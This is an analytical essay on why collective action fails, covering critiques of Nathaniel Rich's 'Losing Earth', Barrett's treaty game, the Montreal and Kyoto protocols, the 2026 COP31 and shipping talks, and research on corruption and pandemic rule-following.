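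The lack of opposition may also have been misleading, since companies have little reason to fight a law that no one has drafted. After the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger in 1979, a manager at Exxon advised the company to start "a very aggressive defensive program" because legislation was likely. The New York Review of Books pointed out that nobody tested the industry's apparent willingness to cooperate, because nobody made a substantive proposal.

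Critics responded within days. Aronoff (2018), in *What the ‘New York Times’ Climate Blockbuster Missed*, asked, "Who is the 'we'?" She argued that the failure of the United States, which produced about 15 per cent of the world's emissions, was not a failure of all humanity. Jacobin's *How Not to Talk About Climate Change* (2018) likewise objected that Rich's "handful of people" all lived in the United States, and a few dozen American insiders are a poor sample for drawing conclusions about human nature.

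The meeting in the Netherlands provides a better test because it brought many countries together. *Musing about Losing Earth* (Gavin, 2018), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, invited discussion of the article, and a reader, Roger Albin, asked why most nations had been willing to endorse a hard cap if the human mind cannot cope with such long periods. A mental limit that all the delegates shared cannot explain why the Americans refused. This is a good answer to Rich's word "incapable", although the other countries never had to keep to a cap, which is harder than agreeing to one.

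Two days after Rich's article appeared, the writer Naomi Klein blamed bad timing in *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not “Human Nature”* (2018). Scientists raised the alarm in the late 1980s, just as governments were embracing neoliberalism, the programme of deregulation, privatisation and free trade. Cutting emissions would have required strict regulation and public investment, which conflicted with that programme. She also argued that new trade agreements outlawed some climate measures, such as favouring local green industries.

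Klein's explanation has the advantage of naming something that changed. But events that coincide need not be cause and effect, so she needs comparisons between countries or periods, and she offers some. She admits that Soviet socialism was an environmental disaster and praises the policies of Denmark, Sweden and Uruguay. Yet Denmark and Sweden are capitalist countries, so capitalism alone cannot explain why they did better than the United States. Her examples better support a claim about particular governments and rules. She also draws on the flattering picture of human nature when she says people lived for most of history in societies with far more respect for natural systems.

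Klein was not entirely fair to Rich either. She wrote that, in his view, people seem to be "wired" to obsess over the present. Aronoff's fuller quotation shows that Rich had written that we have "trained ourselves, whether culturally or evolutionarily" to do so, and people can change this training if it is cultural.

Rich's article also described other causes, including obstruction by John Sununu, President Bush's chief of staff. But when interviewed about the article in Nieman Storyboard's *A conversation with Nathaniel Rich on “Losing Earth”*, he said that debate had overlooked a "larger human question: Why is it so hard for us to act?" That remark and his use of "incapable" and "except ourselves" make his critics' reading reasonable, even if he meant something milder.

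The journalist Emily Atkin, whom Gavin quoted, combined the two explanations. She thought Rich's remarks about people's limited foresight were worth considering, but added that the fossil fuel industry and Republicans understood this weakness and had exploited it for thirty years.

### Greedy executives and "the system"

Many of Rich's critics also explained events by people's character. Mother Jones ran the headline *The Times Fails to Name and Shame Climate Villains* (2018), and Klein wrote of "the greed and corruption of a tiny elite". Rich himself called the fossil fuel industry "purely sociopathic" in his interview. These writers blamed the character of a few people instead of everyone's, which may be an improvement, but their inference needs the same check as the one about the man who stayed away from the canal, which is to ask what most people would have done in an oil executive's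 job.

Suppose that a carbon tax would cost an oil company £2 billion, and that £20 million of lobbying would cut the chance of the tax by 5 percentage points. The lobbying would save the company £100 million on average, so an executive who wants to keep his job has a strong reason to pay for it. Suppose also that a citizen would gain £100 from the tax, and that writing to a minister would raise its chance by one in a million. Her letter would gain her a hundredth of a penny on average. The tax could therefore fail even if 50 million such citizens would gain £5 billion from it in total. This is Olson's argument about large groups, and it holds even if nobody is unusually greedy or short-sighted.

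Greed by itself does not even predict which side a company will take. A greedy owner of wind farms would lobby for the tax.

Character may still have made a difference. Atkinson and Jacquet contrast Lee Raymond of ExxonMobil, who stepped up the company's opposition to climate policy and research, with John Browne of BP, who publicly accepted climate science and decided not to make political donations to counter climate action in the United States. Both men ran giant oil companies, so the industry's incentives cannot fully explain their different behavior. Their companies may have faced different pressures, but the comparison suggests that executives had some choice.

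The economist Peter Dorman complained that both sides had avoided a real explanation. In *Mush versus Mush on Climate Change* (2018), he asked whether the scientists and activists who wanted to act were "a bunch of mutants", and said that human nature "explains everything and nothing". He criticized Klein almost as harshly, objecting that capitalism is a set of institutions, not an ideology, and that some neoliberals support climate action. His own explanation was that investors fought effective policies because they expected those policies to reduce the value of what they owned.

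Dorman's version is better because someone could check it. It names the people who blocked the policy and what they stood to lose, and it predicts that companies with more to lose will fight harder. He suggested one test himself. Most climate policies had no perceptible effect on asset prices when governments adopted them, which he took as a sign that the policies were weak. (Investors might also have seen them coming, in which case prices would have moved earlier.)

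"The system" can be as empty an explanation as "human nature". If a writer blames capitalism whenever a climate policy fails and credits a country's socialist tradition whenever one succeeds, no event could prove her wrong. Capitalism and human short-sightedness did not stop countries from agreeing in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so neither explains much about climate inaction without an account of what was different about carbon dioxide.

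### The personal carbon footprint

BP is the best-known example of a company accused of protecting itself by presenting climate change as a matter of individual responsibility. In the mid-2000s, it ran advertisements encouraging people to think about their carbon footprint, the greenhouse gas emissions caused by their way of life, and offered an online calculator to estimate it.

The advertisements show what BP asked people to think about, but not why. An oil company does benefit if people see emissions as a matter of personal habits, so the charge is plausible. But BP, then led by Browne, was also trying to look greener than its rivals. It could have wanted both a better reputation and weaker regulation. Internal plans would be much better evidence of the campaign's purpose than the fact that BP stood to gain. The campaign's effects don't depend on its purpose, however. In some experiments,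 reminding people of their own green habits made them less willing to support a carbon tax, and a reminder given in good faith could do the same.

Critics of the footprint often say that 100 companies are responsible for 71 per cent of emissions since 1988, a figure Aronoff repeats. She also cites a 2015 Oxfam study in which the richest 10 per cent of people accounted for about half of emissions and the poorest half for only 10 per cent. The companies' share and the richest people's share add up to about 121 per cent, so some emissions must be counted in both. The carbon dioxide from a tank of petrol, for example, can count against both the company that sold the petrol and the driver who burned it. The 71 per cent figure therefore does not mean that households are responsible for only the remaining 29 per cent.

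Judging by Oxfam's figures, the choices of the richest people seem to matter most. The world's emissions would fall by about 17 per cent if the richest tenth cut theirs by a third, compared with 10 per cent if the poorest half cut theirs to nothing. A campaign that asks everyone to contribute in the same way doesn't account for this difference.

Persuading people to change is harder. Besides the review that found gains of 1 to 3 per cent, the 2025 article cites an analysis of more than 3 million observations in which attempts to change household behaviour had small, short-lived effects. This is evidence that persuasion has little effect, but household choices can still matter. If a carbon tax led rich people to fly less and insulate their homes, much of the reduction in emissions would come from household choices.

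One household's choice can also influence others. Gifford describes a neighbourhood in which 7 of 44 residents had installed solar panels. A map of who lived near whom and who talked to whom helped explain why so many had.

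## How treaty design affects cooperation on ozone and climate

A government that wants fewer large cars on its roads can tax petrol and fine people who evade the tax, but it cannot tax or fine other governments. Each country decides for itself whether to join a treaty, so the treaty's rules have to work without an outside enforcer. This makes treaties a hard test of the view that rules can solve collective action problems.

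In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) used a simple game to work out how many countries a treaty can keep as members under these conditions.

### Why a treaty can stop at three countries

Suppose there are ten identical countries. When one cuts its emissions, it bears a cost of 10, and all ten gain 4 each.

| Countries that cut | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
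|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −6 | 4 |
| Two | −2 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 12 |
| Four | 6 | 16 |
| Ten | 30 | – |

A country is better off by 6 if it does not cut emissions, whatever the others do. Without a treaty, no country cuts, even though each of the ten would get 30 if they all did.

Suppose instead that countries can sign a treaty whose members decide together whether to cut. Two members would do nothing, because each would lose 2 by cutting. Three members would cut, because each would gain 2. None of the three wants to leave, because the remaining two would then stop cutting and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0. A fourth country will not join, because the other three will cut without it, and it gets 12 by staying out but only 6 by joining. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of cutting divided by the benefit to each country,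 here 10/4, or 2.5. The treaty produces a total gain of 90 out of a possible 300, and the seven outsiders get 84 of it.

The ten countries could try a tougher treaty, under which none of them cuts if any one refuses. If one refused, though, the other nine would get 26 each by cutting anyway and nothing by carrying out their threat. They would probably agree to drop it. Barrett argued that diplomats can always renegotiate in this way, so a threat works only if the countries that have to carry it out would still want to when the time came.

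Repeating the game does not help. If a country cheats, the others can punish it by not cutting for one round while it makes amends by cutting alone. With three countries, each punisher gets 4 in that round, compared with 2 if they forgive. With four countries, each gets 6 by forgiving, so they forgive, and the threat of punishment is not credible. In another version of the game, Barrett assumed that countries always obey the treaties they sign. The limit was still three countries, because the problem is the countries that don't sign.

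Some problems allow much larger treaties. If cutting emissions cost a country 149 and gave every country 1, then 150 countries could all join, since the treaty would collapse if any of them left. But each would gain only 1. With the original costs and benefits, each of the 150 countries could gain 590 if they all cut emissions, yet only three would. Barrett concluded that treaties achieve least where the world needs them most. He acknowledged that real countries are far from identical and that he had little to say about partial cooperation.

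A trade penalty can change the result. Joining costs a country 6 on balance (it pays 10 and gets 4 back), so any penalty above 6 on outsiders makes joining worthwhile. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost every outsider 1 and cost the member nothing. With three members, the penalty is only 3, so no one else joins. With seven, the penalty is 7, so an eighth country joins, followed by the last two. As in Granovetter's crowds, the outcome depends on whether enough others have already acted. The treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only when eight countries have ratified it, so that no country risks being one of the first few members.

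Trade can also increase a treaty's membership without any penalty. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* starts from a standard model in which stable treaties never have more than three members, and finds that they can be much larger when countries trade fuel and other goods. According to the paper, a larger treaty is better only if it cuts total emissions more than a smaller one would.

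### The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Before the Kyoto talks, some delegates suggested using Montreal as a model, but the negotiators did not copy its penalty for countries that did not join.

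| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with non-members | Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with them | No restrictions |
| Poorer countries | Must phase out the chemicals, with money from richer countries | No required cuts |
| Length of the cuts | Permanent | Five years |
| Leaving | Allowed, but the trade ban then applies | Allowed, with no penalty |
| Results | Almost every country joined and complied | The United States never joined and Canada left |

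The trade ban gave countries a reason to join and discouraged chemical companies from moving factories to countries outside the treaty. Barrett credits the ban with deterring free-riding.

Payments brought in poorer countries, but someone had to fund them. In the game, a poor country that loses 6 by joining needs a payment of at least 6. The other nine countries gain 36 from its cuts, so together they can easily afford this. But if one of them paid the whole amount, it would get only 4 back, so each would rather the others paid. This is a version of the second-order problem. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argued that Montreal's payments changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

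Kyoto did have penalties for members who missed their targets, but Barrett explained why they were useless in the Policy Exchange pamphlet *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). A country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes would have to make up 13 million in the next period. But countries had not yet agreed limits for that period, so the country could demand a more generous limit or refuse to take part. It would also lose the right to trade emission permits, which would hurt the countries that wanted to trade with it. Any binding penalty also required an amendment, which would bind only the countries that ratified it.

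By 2006, Canada's emissions were 28 per cent above its Kyoto Protocol target, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2011. The countries that stayed formally met their targets, partly by buying permits. Japan, for example, bought some from Ukraine, whose emissions had more than halved since 1990. Most of that fall came from the collapse of Soviet industry, so the purchase counted towards Japan's target but did not reduce emissions.

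### Was ozone an easier problem?

The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded mainly because ozone was easier to protect. The Policy Exchange pamphlet accepts much of this explanation. Ozone loss harms every country, while gradual warming may benefit a few. The harm was large, mostly from skin cancer deaths, and replacing ozone-depleting chemicals was fairly cheap. The few companies that made them were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave those companies a new market to replace the one they lost.

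Barrett had earlier calculated that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. In the game, this is like lowering the cost from 10 to 3. A country that acts alone then gains 1, so there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

But that only explains why rich countries acted. Without the treaty, production could have moved abroad, and poorer countries had less reason to give the chemicals up. Montreal's rules also helped produce cheap substitutes. A panel of experts who work closely with the industries concerned advises the treaty's members, who can phase out another chemical when a good substitute appears. A company that invents a substitute can therefore expect customers for it. Kyoto's five-year limits gave a much weaker incentive to anyone designing a power station that would run for forty years.

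States cooperated under the Montreal Protocol, so the claim that sovereign states can never cooperate on a global problem is false. Montreal had both better rules than the Kyoto Protocol and an easier problem to solve, so comparing the two treaties can't show how much of the difference in their results came from the rules. Critics of Ostrom's field studies raised the same objection about villages that had both good rules and trusting neighbours.

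Hydrofluorocarbons allow a fairer comparison because both treaties came to cover them. These gases replaced many of the chemicals that damaged ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto covered them, and in 2016 Montreal's members agreed to phase them down too. The United States never ratified Kyoto, but it ratified the 2016 agreement in 2022. This favours the institutional explanation, though not decisively, since American companies again had substitutes ready to sell.

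### Climate clubs and border charges

Carbon dioxide is harder to control with a ban on trade in particular chemicals, because making almost any product releases some of it. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty. Countries willing to put a price on carbon would form a club and charge a small, uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it.

If a country sells £200 billion of goods a year to the club, a 3 per cent tariff costs it £6 billion, so it joins only if joining would cost less than that on balance. In Nordhaus's simulations, agreements without penalties achieved very little. Modest tariffs brought in most of the world when the agreed carbon price was fairly low, but high prices were much harder to sustain. Countries would also have to negotiate changes to international trade law before the plan could take effect.

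The European Union's carbon border charge is the nearest thing to a real test, but it is much narrower. Since January 2026, it has applied to some imports, including steel, cement and aluminium. Importers pay for the emissions from making these goods at roughly the price EU producers pay, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price is €75 a tonne, the importer owes the EU €150. If the exporting country charges its own steelmaker the same carbon price, its government collects the €150 instead.

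That gives governments a reason to price carbon. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, though it had other reasons too. A government can also price carbon in its export industries while doing little elsewhere, and companies may send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest to other customers. Importers do not have to buy their first certificates until 2027, so it is too early to tell how much the charge will reduce emissions.

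Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, reported that many developing countries had already complained at that year's climate summit about harm from trade measures such as the EU's charge. Barrett had warned in 2009 that if one country decided alone when to restrict trade, as a bill then before the US Congress proposed, others would see the restrictions as illegitimate and might start a trade war.

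### When everyone has to agree

UN climate summits take their main decisions by consensus, because countries have never agreed on a rule for voting. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the final political deal at the November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The usual complaint about consensus is instead that it lets oil producers block strong measures.

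Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, blamed the EU, which they said had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were ready to accept the deal despite its weaknesses. Both reports suggest that countries wanting a stronger text used their veto. If the summit had voted, the weak deal might well have passed.

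A vote also cannot make a country carry out a policy it opposes. But under consensus, one determined group can stop all the others from recording what they agree on. At Antalya, around 80 countries avoided this by signing a separate pledge to get 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. The pledge carries no trade penalty, so Barrett's game would predict that countries will keep it mainly where electrification already suits them.

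Changing the consensus rule has proved difficult. Papua New Guinea and Mexico had proposed an amendment to allow voting, but the summit put it on hold on the first day, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). After the talks collapsed, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced reforms that included more diplomacy between summits and stronger advice to host countries, but did not end the consensus rule, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

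Negotiators working on a plastics treaty face a similar problem. They started in 2022 and planned to finish in two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Rounds in Busan and Geneva ended without agreement (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026). The draft rules would allow a vote as a last resort, but some countries objected, so in practice negotiators have sought consensus.

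About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to address growth in production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported in December 2026 that the chair, Julio Cordano, had written a guide for the next round of talks, in Nairobi in March 2027. It includes optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty. Cordano defended it by saying that the final treaty must be one that "everybody can accept, at the end of the day".

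The 100 countries could write their own treaty instead. If it limited only their own production, factories might move to countries outside it, as makers of ozone-damaging chemicals might have done without the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. The 100 countries would need some version of that ban, and it would work only if the outsiders wanted to sell to them badly enough.

### The shipping framework

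The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, can take votes, so its recent talks help show whether consensus rules are the main obstacle. Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, the IMO approved a draft framework that would have limited emissions from ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits. Part of the money would have helped poorer countries clean up their shipping.

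In October 2025, member states voted to postpone the decision on formally adopting the framework for a year, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). When they met again, they postponed it a second time. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that most countries had supported the main design but a handful had prevented progress.

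The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, explained the lack of a vote on adoption by saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree later on guidelines and ways to check compliance (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He may be right, since both need the cooperation of countries that register ships and run ports. But if an organisation will not outvote its strongest opponents, they can block decisions even though its rules give them no veto.

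Members agreed instead on the outline of a new text, which is weaker than the original framework according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The original had two levels of target, with different charges for missing each. The new outline starts with a single level that will split into two at an unspecified date, and it gives no figures for the targets. Companies that miss the targets could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. Because the investment could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027.

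Trade penalties can also be used to discourage cooperation. Before the 2025 vote, the American government threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and other measures. In Barrett's game, each member of a three-country treaty gains only 2, so a powerful outsider could break up the treaty by imposing a penalty of 3 on any country that stayed in it. Nordhaus's tariff depends on the largest economies being in the club.

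### Can sovereign states be bound?

After the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, political scientist Samuel Goldman drew a gloomy conclusion from failures like these. In *The naive fantasy of global action on climate change*, published in The Week, he applied Olson's argument about large groups to countries, comparing them to passengers on a big sinking ship who leave the bailing to one another.

Goldman wrote that individuals are sometimes willing to be heroes, but that elected officials "can't always afford to be". If a minister accepts a cost of 10 for her country in return for a benefit of 4, citizens may reasonably object because she is spending their money. National governments solve such problems by forcing people to pay taxes, but no world body can force a country to give up coal. Goldman therefore expected governments to agree on minimal commitments and then abandon them. He advised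 each country to prepare for a warmer world through more nuclear power, less building on low coasts and aid to countries that could not afford to adapt.

This argument is better than one that blames human nature, because it explains why generous people might still fail. Part of Goldman's forecast has also come true. He warned that a Republican president might withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and Donald Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025. The talks of late 2026 also fit his view.

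However, Goldman needs more than the premise that nobody can force a state to cooperate. Countries joined the Montreal Protocol voluntarily because its trade rules and payments made membership worthwhile, and almost none has had reason to regret it. Barrett also assumes that states are sovereign, but he concludes that cooperation depends on costs and benefits, which treaties can sometimes change. Whether treaties can change them enough for carbon dioxide is an open question. Trade penalties are expensive for the countries that impose them, and the threat of a penalty large enough to influence a big economy may not be credible.

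Goldman also wrote that action by one country "just won't work" because the problem is so big. One country can't stop climate change, but it can make cutting emissions cheaper for others. If early buyers of solar panels help bring the cost of cutting emissions down from 10 to 3, other countries will cut theirs without being asked. Treaties that fund research or set common technical standards could therefore succeed even where limits on emissions fail.

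### Preventing disasters in the laboratory

In Barrett's game, each cut produces the same benefit, however many countries have already cut. But the climate may have tipping points, beyond which damage becomes much worse. In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) study this possibility with what they call the disaster game. Each player in a group receives real money, which they will probably lose in a simulated disaster unless the group contributes enough to prevent it. If the group succeeds, the players keep whatever they did not contribute.

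The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues used an early version of this game in 2008. Six students received €40 each and needed to contribute a total of €120 over ten rounds. If the group fell short, each student risked losing all the money they had kept. If all six contributed equally to reach the target, each would keep €20.

| Chance of disaster if the group falls short | Average amount a player keeps if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
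|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 out of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 out of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 out of 10 |

The size of the risk mattered. Even a selfish player should pay €20 to avoid a 90 per cent chance of disaster if the others are doing so and the group needs his share. All six players paying €20 is an equilibrium, and so is nobody paying. Yet half of the groups failed, perhaps because some players waited for others to make up the difference. A treaty might help such a group just by setting out how much each player should pay, without punishing anyone.

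Real negotiators don't know exactly where the danger begins, and that uncertainty can undo this advantage. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg later found that groups who knew the exact target usually reached it, while groups who knew only a range nearly always failed. When nobody knows which contribution will determine whether the group succeeds, each player has less reason to contribute.

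Andrews and colleagues adapt the game to other features of climate change. In some versions, players choose between a reliable technology and a risky one that might achieve more. In others, they can pay only to protect a different group, as people today might pay to protect later generations. Some versions make the cost of prevention depend on the players' own earlier restraint. In others, leaders know the cost and citizens have to decide whether to believe them.

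Researchers use these experiments because they help to separate incentives from the confusion of real politics. But a student who contributes €20 is spending her own money and needs nobody's approval, whereas a climate negotiator needs the approval of ministers, a parliament and eventually voters.

### Is a state like a selfish person?

Writers on treaties often switch between people and countries without saying so. In an article for Project Syndicate, the economist Petros Sekeris attributed the lack of climate action to the tragedy of the commons, which he applied to any actor, "whether a country or a person". He rejected the idea that leaders were insane or irrational. Someone who argues that a country will be selfish because its citizens are commits the fallacy of composition, and someone who concludes from a country's refusal to sign a treaty that its citizens are selfish commits the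 fallacy of division.

American treaty law shows why both inferences fail. Ratifying a treaty takes 67 of the Senate's 100 votes, while passing an ordinary climate law usually takes 60. The Policy Exchange pamphlet pointed out that this gap influenced President Obama's strategy of seeking a domestic law before negotiating a treaty. If 63 senators were willing to act, the country could pass a law but not ratify a treaty, so whether it looked responsible or selfish would depend on which one its president proposed.

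Sekeris's own example also makes it hard to treat a state as one person. George W. Bush ended American participation in Kyoto during his first term. Sekeris argued that he needed the support of the mining and oil industries for his re-election. In his second term, Bush created the largest ocean reserve in the world. His character had presumably not changed much, but he could not run again. One president is weak evidence, and the reserve probably cost the oil industry much less than Kyoto would have.

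Barrett's game does not depend on either fallacy. It assumes that each government compares the costs and benefits to its country and picks the better option, without saying anything about what its citizens are like. That assumption is the missing premise that turns an argument about countries into a valid one, and it may be false. Australia refused to ratify Kyoto until 2007, when a new government took office and reversed the decision at once. The costs and benefits to Australia as a whole had hardly changed. (The treaty allowed Australia to increase its emissions by 8 per cent, so the decision did not require much sacrifice.)

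The game still explains a good deal, because governments of very different kinds face the same temptation to let others pay. But its cost of 10 for each country is a total, and some people within the country bear far more of it than others. Suppose a coal region would lose 9 and the rest of the country would lose 1, while the benefit of 4 was spread evenly across the population. The region's representatives would fight the treaty, and a trade penalty that fell on exporters elsewhere might not change their minds. Paying miners to retrain might do more to bring that country into the treaty than a higher tariff.

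## Corruption, pandemic rules and the race to build AI

People who explain why some countries are more corrupt than others usually blame either culture or weak law enforcement. The two are hard to separate, because a society that tolerates bribery is also unlikely to prosecute it. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, got round this by studying officials from 149 countries who all worked in the same city and, until 2002, could ignore the same law.

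### Unpaid parking fines

The officials were diplomats at the United Nations in New York, whose immunity meant nobody could make them pay parking fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. Their most common offence usually involved blocking somebody's driveway or business entrance. Fisman and Miguel counted this as corruption because the diplomats abused an official privilege for private gain.

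In October 2002, the US State Department let the city take away the diplomatic number plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98 per cent. The table shows six of the countries and an index of corruption in each, where a higher number means more corruption.

| Country | Corruption index, 1998 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, after |
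|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait and Colombia don't fit a cultural explanation well, and the raw correlation between corruption at home and tickets per diplomat was weak, at about 0.18. The pattern became clear once Fisman and Miguel controlled for the number of diplomats each country had. Moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's was then associated with about 80 per cent fewer tickets. Controlling for national income made little difference, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise simply because rich countries bought more parking spaces. It also held for tickets issued at night and well away from the UN, when the diplomats were probably not working.

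All the diplomats had the same immunity, so immunity alone cannot explain why Egyptians and Norwegians parked so differently. The difference could reasonably be attributed to the diplomats' backgrounds, but the rules also mattered. When the rules changed, Egyptian diplomats' tickets fell from 141 a year each to less than one.

"Background" could mean fear of punishment at home as well as conscience. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, few of them about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who offended early in their posting also did not leave New York sooner. These findings make punishment at home an unlikely explanation, though Fisman and Miguel could not rule it out.

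The new rule cut tickets by roughly the same proportion for corrupt and clean countries. If diplomats from one country collected 50 tickets a year and those from another collected 10, a 98 per cent cut would leave them with 1 and 0.2. Background would still make a fivefold difference, but the gap would have shrunk from 40 tickets to less than one. A researcher who reports percentages will find that culture matters as much as ever, while a resident with a clear driveway will hardly notice it. (Violations had also dropped after the attacks of September 2001, so the new rule does not explain the whole difference between the two periods. The drop in late 2002 was much sharper.)

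Good habits also seem to have weakened while nobody enforced the law. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few. The difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

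### Who will enforce rules against corruption?

The rule worked because officials in New York were willing to take the plates away. Fisman and Miguel point out that in many poorer countries, a new rule does not always lead to more enforcement.

Most anti-corruption programmes rely on principal-agent theory, in which an official (the agent) takes bribes because the people he answers to (the principals) cannot watch him closely enough. The usual remedies are to monitor officials more closely, give them less discretion and punish them harder. In 2013, the political scientists Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell argued that these remedies fail where corruption is normal, because they depend on honest principals, who are scarce there. They saw systemic corruption as a collective action problem. Everyone might be better off without bribes, but a person gains little by refusing them while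 others carry on. Enforcement then faces the second-order problem, because a person also gains little by punishing others for bribery.

Suppose a customs officer can take a bribe of £100, and an inspector always finds out. An honest inspector fines him £300, while a corrupt one takes £50 to keep quiet. On average, the officer profits from taking the bribe if fewer than a fifth of inspectors are honest. If only one in twenty is honest, even doubling the fine to £600 will not deter him. If most inspectors are honest, the original fine is more than enough to deter him.

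Marquette and Peiffer (2018), in *Grappling with the "real politics" of systemic corruption*, agreed that people's expectations of one another matter, but objected to treating the two theories as rivals. Principal-agent theory assumes that principals have interests but does not require them to be honest. A minister who takes a share of the bribes has no interest in stopping them, so the theory predicts that he won't. Both theories imply that better monitoring and firmer penalties reduce corruption, as they would in the customs office if enough inspectors were honest. Trust is only one of more than thirty factors that researchers think affect whether groups cooperate.

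Marquette and Peiffer's more controversial claim was that corruption lasts because it solves problems for people. Citizens pay bribes to get services that the state provides unevenly. Leaders of poor countries, who can raise little in tax, hold their governments together by paying off powerful supporters. Marquette and Peiffer also cite research in India by the anthropologist Akhil Gupta, who observed that people often criticised a senior official for failing to get a relative or fellow villager a government job. An official who makes such an appointment may think he is doing his duty, even if an outsider puts it down to greed.

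Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2019), in *Getting the basic nature of systemic corruption right*, replied that what solves a problem for an individual in the short term is still a problem for society, which is a warning against the fallacy of composition. A bribe may get one patient treated sooner, but if every patient pays one, the queue is as long as before. They also feared that the argument they were replying to would give corrupt elites an excuse to carry on, and they expected those elites to be the last to introduce reforms.

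An experiment in Lagos, Nigeria, supports part of their case. Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021), in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, had people play a game for real money against what they believed was a stranger elsewhere in the city. Each started with $5. The player could pay a $1.50 bribe to take the stranger's $5 and leave with $8.50. Among players who had read no message, 41 per cent paid. A message that corruption was widespread raised the chance of paying by 13 percentage points. Messages about corruption, including some meant to be encouraging, typically backfired among people who already thought it was widespread.

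However, a bribe in this game was worth $3.50 no matter how many other people in Lagos paid one, so the message cannot have worked by changing the player's incentives. It probably made bribery feel more normal, which is a weaker mechanism than the trap that Persson and colleagues describe, though the two could reinforce each other. The game also counts against the idea that Nigerians are corrupt by nature. With no enforcement, 59 per cent of the players who had not read the message turned down a gain larger than a day's minimum wage.

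The claim that reforms based on enforcement always fail under systemic corruption is too strong. U4, a research service that works with the campaign group Transparency International, reviewed 55 studies from 2021 to 2025 in *What works in anti-corruption*. Twenty found that a measure clearly reduced corruption, 29 found that it did so only under certain conditions, three found no effect and three found that it backfired. Of the four studies of sanctions, one found a clear reduction, two found a reduction only under certain conditions and one found no effect. These totals combine experiments with correlational studies and don't separate very corrupt countries from the rest. U4's *Alternative strategies to improve public sector integrity* (2025) concluded that in very corrupt countries, monitoring and transparency are unlikely to succeed on their own but can do more alongside other changes,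 such as new leadership at the top.

### Pandemic fatigue

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some British politicians and commentators expected people to tire of restrictions. The psychologists Reicher and Drury wrote in *Pandemic fatigue?*, published in January 2021, that this prediction had been used as a reason to delay restrictions in March 2020 and again in October, and to loosen them at Christmas. Rule-breaking was blamed on stupid or selfish "covidiots".

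Reicher and Drury argued that most people were following the pandemic rules. Surveys found that about 90 per cent or more kept to the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, and observations in public places also suggested high adherence. The public thought other people were behaving much worse. Reicher and Drury attributed this mistake to the availability effect, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. House parties come to mind more easily than families watching television because they make the news.

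Self-isolation was the exception, with only about 18 per cent of people who had the virus, or had been in contact with someone who did, staying at home as instructed. The same population was wearing masks and keeping its distance, so a general lack of public spirit is a poor explanation. Isolating is much harder than either of those. A worker who earns £80 a day and has no sick pay loses £800 over ten working days, and she also needs a spare room and someone to do her shopping.

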